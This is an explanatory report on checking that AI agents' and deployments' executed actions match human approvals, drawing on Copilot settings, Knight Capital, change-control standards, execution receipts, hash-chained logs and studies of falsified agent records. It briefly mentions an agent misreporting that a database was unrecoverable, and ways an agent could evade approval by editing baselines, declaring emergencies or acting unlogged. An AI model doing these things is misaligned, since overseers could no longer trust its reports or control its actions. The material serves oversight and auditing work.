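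A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. The September announcement doesn't exclude those pull requests from Copilot's approvals. A team that turns on both features should check whether one Copilot tool can supply the required approval for code that another wrote. A second model may find mistakes, but its approval isn't a person's decision. The approval may also be for an older version of the code, because Copilot automatically reviews a pull request only once unless the team selects "Review new pushes".

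When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub's automated jobs, called workflows, don't run by default until a person gives separate approval by clicking "Approve and run workflows". GitHub warns that workflows can have access to secrets and tells reviewers to look especially closely at changes to workflow files. A team can also require a particular group to approve any change in the folder that holds those files, using a rule described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

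Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot coding agent's Actions workflows run without human approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for approval delays test results for Copilot's code. Skipping approval is reasonable if the workflows have no access to secrets and can't change anything outside the test machine. If some workflows can deploy or publish, the team could run the tests automatically in a separate workflow and still require approval for the rest.

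## Checking afterwards that what ran was approved: change management and execution receipts

### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because its new code had reached only seven of eight servers. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

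The servers ran a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. The new code was meant to replace an unused function called Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that had once turned the function on. Knight began installing the code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

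On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and it hadn't retested Power Peg afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

The order describes what Knight intended, not a formal approval, but the plan worked on the servers where Knight carried it out. A digest of the new code wouldn't have revealed the problem, because nobody had altered the code. Knight needed to compare what each server contained with the plan. According to the SEC, a "simple double-check" could have found the missed server, and there was time for one before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't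 designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. This made things worse, because the flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. An agent that sees a deployment fail may propose rolling back to the previous version. A rollback is a new action and needs its own approval, since the rest of the system may no longer work with the old code.

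### Comparing approved changes with actual ones

Many organisations record each planned change in a ticket that names the approver, the machines to be changed and the hours when the change may take place (the maintenance window). They also keep a baseline, a record of how each system should be configured. File-integrity monitoring software regularly computes digests of important files and reports any file whose digest differs from the baseline.

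Suppose a ticket approves a new version of migrate.py on eight servers between 11:00 and 12:00. Afterwards, the team compares the ticket with what the monitoring software found:

| What the ticket says | What the software found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New migrate.py on server 3 | A file with the approved digest | Someone made the change as approved |
| New migrate.py on server 8 | The old file | Someone missed a server, as at Knight |
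| Nothing about config.py | A different config.py on server 5 | Someone made an unapproved change or an unrecorded emergency fix |
| New migrate.py on server 6 by 12:00 | The approved file, installed at 14:00 | Someone made the right change outside the window |

The team has to check each detected change against the ticket and each item on the ticket against the detected changes. Checking only the detected changes would miss server 8, where nothing changed, and checking only the items on the ticket would miss config.py. The software can also miss a file that someone changes and restores between two scans. If an agent can edit the baseline, it can make its own unapproved change look normal.

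The US standards agency NIST covers this process in control CM-3 of its SP 800-53 catalogue. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the text for cloud companies that serve the US government. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need control, approve or reject each proposal, carry out the approved ones, keep records and monitor the work. Enhancement CM-3(1) blocks changes until they are approved, and enhancement CM-3(7) calls for a review of the system to find unauthorised changes.

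FedRAMP includes CM-3 in its Class C and Class D baselines, and CM-3(1) only in Class D. Neither baseline includes CM-3(7), the enhancement closest to the comparison in the table. Both include CM-4(2), which requires checking, after each change, that the affected security controls still work. According to NIST's discussion of CM-3, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, audits cover activity before and after a change.

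Teams also hold a review afterwards, because matching files don't show that the change achieved its purpose. The new migrate.py could have the approved digest on all eight servers and still run too slowly.

In an emergency, there may be no time to wait for approval. Tarleton State University's *CM-3* says that a change process should cover emergency changes and exceptions. A team might let the engineer on duty repair a website at 02:00 and have a manager review the repair at 09:00. The record of this retrospective approval should show both times, because the manager can no longer prevent the change. UT Austin's slides recommend stronger identity checks and logging for emergency changes, and say that the absence of an operator never implies permission. An agent shouldn't be able to declare the emergency itself, because it could then avoid approval at any time.

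### A matching receipt and a mismatching one

An execution receipt supports the same comparison for a single action. In UT Austin's design, before the program acts, it records the approved action's digest, the expected effects and a way to undo them. During execution, it adds the approval's identity, the preconditions it rechecked and the credentials it used. Afterwards, it adds the identifiers of anything it created on other systems, the effects it observed and the results of any checks.

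Here are two invented receipts for the migration, with shortened digests:

| Field | Monday's run | Tuesday's run |
|---|---|---|
| Approval identifier | 881 | 882 |
| Approver | The developer | The developer |
| Approved manifest digest | 5b20…e1 | 91d4…7a |
| Executed manifest digest | 5b20…e1 | c36e…08 |
| migrate.py, approved and executed | 8a11…4c, 8a11…4c | 8a11…4c, 8a11…4c |
| config.py, approved and executed | 20fd…93, 20fd…93 | 20fd…93, e7b5…16 |
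| Database, approved and executed | db-staging, db-staging | db-staging, db-archive |
| Start and end | 11:00:02, 11:04:40 | 11:00:01, 11:03:55 |
| Outcome | Completed without errors | Completed without errors |
| Signer | The gateway | The gateway |

Monday's manifest digests match, so the gateway ran the action that the developer approved. Tuesday's digests differ, and those of the individual files show that someone edited config.py after the approval. The new version sent the migration to a different database. Without those extra fields, the developer would know that something had changed but not what.

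Tuesday's migration still completed without errors, so a report listing only failed runs would omit it. A gateway that compared the digests before the run would have blocked the migration, but this one only recorded them. The developer now has to find out what happened to the archive database.

The gateway should save the first part of the receipt before starting the migration. If it writes everything at the end, a crash could leave no record that the migration began. With an unfinished receipt, the developer at least knows which database to inspect.

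### Signatures and hash chains

A signature on a receipt shows which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't reveal a deleted receipt, so many designs also link receipts in a hash chain, where each entry includes the digest of the one before. If r_i is the i-th receipt and h_i is its entry's digest, then

h_i = SHA-256(JCS({previous: h_(i−1), receipt: r_i})).

If someone edits the third of five receipts in a log, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier system by Kodathala, reports the first mismatch in the chain. The system can also erase a record's encrypted contents while leaving its place in the chain intact, which helps when a company must delete personal data.

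Anyone who controls the log and its signing key can edit the third receipt and recompute every later entry. They can also delete the last two receipts, and the remaining three will still form a valid chain. The operator can make such changes detectable by regularly giving the latest digest to an outside party. An auditor who received h_5 at noon would notice if the operator later presented a different history of those five receipts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording such digests on a blockchain, because a log kept entirely by the operator still requires people to trust the operator.

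Agent Step-Up keeps the user's passkey signature as its receipt. An outsider with the user's public key and the service's identifier can check the signature without contacting the gateway. The check took about 0.14 milliseconds in tests. The signature proves that the user's device approved a particular digest, but not that the action ran or how it ended. The gateway records later steps in a hash-chained log protected by a secret key. Whoever holds that key could rewrite the log, so an outsider has to trust the gateway's account of the execution.

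in-toto, an open framework for recording how people build software, uses signed statements called attestations. An attestation identifies a file by its digest and can state which source code and build steps produced it. For a deployment, a build service could sign an attestation that a container image came from commit a1f4c09, and the pipeline could check it before installing the image. This connects the reviewed code to the installed image, provided the build service is honest and nobody has stolen its key.

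Agent frameworks offer much less by default. In their October audit, Kodathala and colleagues concluded that none of the runtimes they examined produces an approval record that a third party can verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned value in the saved run, so an auditor can't tell whether a person gave it. This finding comes from reading the runtimes' interfaces, not from a test.

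*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for records of whole runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep a log that only the framework writes. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed with 15 of the 16.

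### When the log is valid but incomplete

A hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, including false entries. Dai and colleagues added a chain to the coding tool aider and then made the tool falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing calls. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five tools would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate is little evidence about other software.

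Careful reading didn't make up for this. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Comparing the harness's own record with a separate log worked much better. In that log, the researchers recorded the messages between harness and model and the programs that ran. On a new set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The alterations were small changes made by the researchers' own script, and the separate log doesn't show what a person approved.

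*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to approvals, using an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of every such email to an outside address. The agent, a server that stores approvals, and the mail gateway that delivers the messages each keep records.

| Email | Agent's log | Approval server | Mail gateway | Finding |
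|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names an approval | Has that approval, for this recipient and attachment | Delivered the same attachment to the same recipient | Follows the policy |
| tx-23 | Has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window | Has no approval, and its log is complete | Delivered the email | Breaks the policy |
| Extra email | Has no entry | Has no matching approval | Delivered an email from the agent's account | Undecided |

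The confirmation for tx-23 doesn't count because the agent's own interface recorded it and the server has no approval covering the email. If the server had lost its log for that hour, the missing approval would prove nothing, so Zhao would leave the case undecided.

It is unclear who sent the extra email, even though the agent's log is signed and its hash chain is intact. The agent may have sent it without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would make it easier to tell which happened.

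Email tx-23 alone disproves the claim "a person approves every external email". To support it, an auditor would have to find a matching approval for every email the gateway delivered and confirm that the agent couldn't send email by another route.

The receiving service can also provide the second record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), a service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and submits it to a transparency log, which returns proof that it holds the entry. The owner can later search for every receipt issued for the agent's access token and may find calls that the harness left out. This works only with services that take part, and a service could still misreport its own mistakes.

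### Draft standards for receipts

At least four proposals for a common receipt format were active in autumn 2026. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a receipt that records whether a policy allowed a call. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies one that also records the outcome. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the caller sign the same record too. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes receipts that an operator can register in a transparency log.

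| Draft | Version and date | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| xkumakichi | 02, June 2026 | December 21, 2026 |
| Toraman | 01, August 2026 | February 16, 2027 |
| Sahu | 00, August 2026 | February 17, 2027 |
| Farley | 03, August 2026 | March 2, 2027 |

All four are individual or independent submissions, so none is an IETF standard. An Internet-Draft lasts at most six months unless someone updates it. Sahu mentions several other drafts with overlapping aims. A company that adopts one of these formats now may have to convert its records later.

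An IETF working group has taken up a broader draft on agent identity, called AIMS. According to Zhao, it requires audit records that reveal tampering, but the minimum fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A record with only those fields couldn't show whether the agent emailed the approved person. Zhao also lists two standards on logging by AI systems. In September 2026, the international ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

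### Checking effects

Even a complete and truthful record of a call may not show what the call did. Toraman's draft distinguishes three claims that a receipt doesn't prove: that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the receiving system reported a result, and that the intended physical effect occurred. The format's approver field contains only what the signer chose to write, and the status "EXECUTED" can mean only that the system attempted the action.

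The digests would have matched for the commit in Wang's test, so a receipt would also need a list of the files the developer expected in the commit and a list of the files it contained. The scratch notes would appear only in the second list.

The agent shouldn't be the one to report these effects. In the Replit incident, the agent said the database couldn't be restored, but the restore worked. For the migration, the harness could use a separate read-only account to count the tables and rows before and after the run, then compare the changes with those the developer expected. This would catch a deleted table but could miss wrong values in the remaining rows.

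Knight could have made a similar comparison while its router was running. The SEC found that the firm had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Such a control could have shown that the router was sending far more orders than customers had placed, but only after the first unwanted trades.

A late check helps more when someone can still prevent or undo the damage. A developer can remove the notes from a commit before sharing it, but she can't take back a sent email. For a change to eight servers, the harness can update one, compare the result with the approval, and continue only if they match. It should stop automatically on a mismatch, since a warning may go unread, as Knight's 97 emails did.
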